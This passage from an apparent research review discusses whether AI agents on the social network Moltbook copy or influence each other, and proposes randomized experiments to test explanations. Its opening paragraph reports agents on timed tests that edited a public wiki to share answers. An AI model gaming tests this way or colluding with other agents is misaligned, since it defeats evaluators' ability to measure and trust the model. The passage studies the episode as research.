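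Agents can conform outside the laboratory too. In June 2026, agents taking timed tests in OpenAI's systems found they could edit a small public wiki and used it to share answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames from this episode. If a page made up a fifth of the list of recent edits, there was about a one-in-five chance that an agent would write on it next. When the usual wording on a page differed from the usual wording elsewhere, agents used the page's wording 72% of the time. Agents on the same page often had the same task, so a shared prompt may explain some of this.

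Several differences could explain why Moltbook differs so much from these cases, and its operators could test each one by assigning conditions at random. They would have to give all of an owner's agents the same condition, since one person may run dozens. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) makes the general point that shuffling recorded data is no substitute for a real intervention.

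One difference is that players of the naming game gain points when they match, while Moltbook doesn't reward agreement. Even upvotes are scarce there, and 53.9% of posts get none. Moltbook could give extra karma, its reputation score, to agents in randomly chosen communities that adopt the label most others use for a topic. It could also upvote random posts and see what their authors write next, as *Good Question!* (2026) did on a question-and-answer site for people. It would need to compare these with posts that got no extra vote. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), even Reddit users who received nothing became less active after the experiment began, because the researchers had selected them during a burst of activity.

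Short memory is a less convincing explanation, at least for the lack of immediate copying, because the wiki's agents copied despite remembering nothing from earlier runs. It could explain why influence doesn't last. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no memory between sessions, but the OpenClaw agents that Wilson and colleagues ran kept a continuous record and summarised it when it grew too long. Researchers could test this explanation by giving randomly chosen agents a summary of their past exchanges each time they woke, then checking whether their posts became more similar to those of the agents they had talked to.

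Conversations on Moltbook may also be too short for agents to persuade each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of post authors never commented under their own posts. The redesign around 1 March gave agents a new checklist that made answering replies their first priority, but post authors did not take part in more threads over the next four days than before. Because every agent got the checklist at once, a slower effect would be hard to separate from other changes. Giving the checklist to half the owners first would have avoided this problem.

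If people were writing many of the posts, the agents' own responses to each other would be hard to see. Testing this requires agents whose owners are known. Wilson and colleagues showed this is feasible by running thirteen of their own agents on Moltbook for a week. Changing the personality file moved the average message length from 9 words to 261, though each setting had only one agent. Researchers could run a larger set, have people prompt a random half of the agents at random times, and compare how much the two halves respond to what they read. The same experiment would show whether Li's timing measure can tell the two halves apart.

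The most likely explanation is that the measures miss most of the influence. Laboratory experiments and the wiki study examine what an agent writes while it can see other agents' choices, whereas Li, Li and Zhou examined agents' later posts, on subjects they chose themselves. Averaging over 20 posts also hides brief effects. If an agent's posts normally have a similarity of 0.1 to a post it has commented on, and one of the next 20 returns to the subject with a similarity of 0.6, the average rises by only 0.025. To test this explanation, Moltbook could add posts containing a harmless invented word to the feeds of randomly chosen agents, then count how often they and the other agents use it in comments and in later posts. If the chosen agents picked up the word and the before-and-after comparison still found nothing, that would suggest the influence reported so far is weak mainly because of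 how it was measured.
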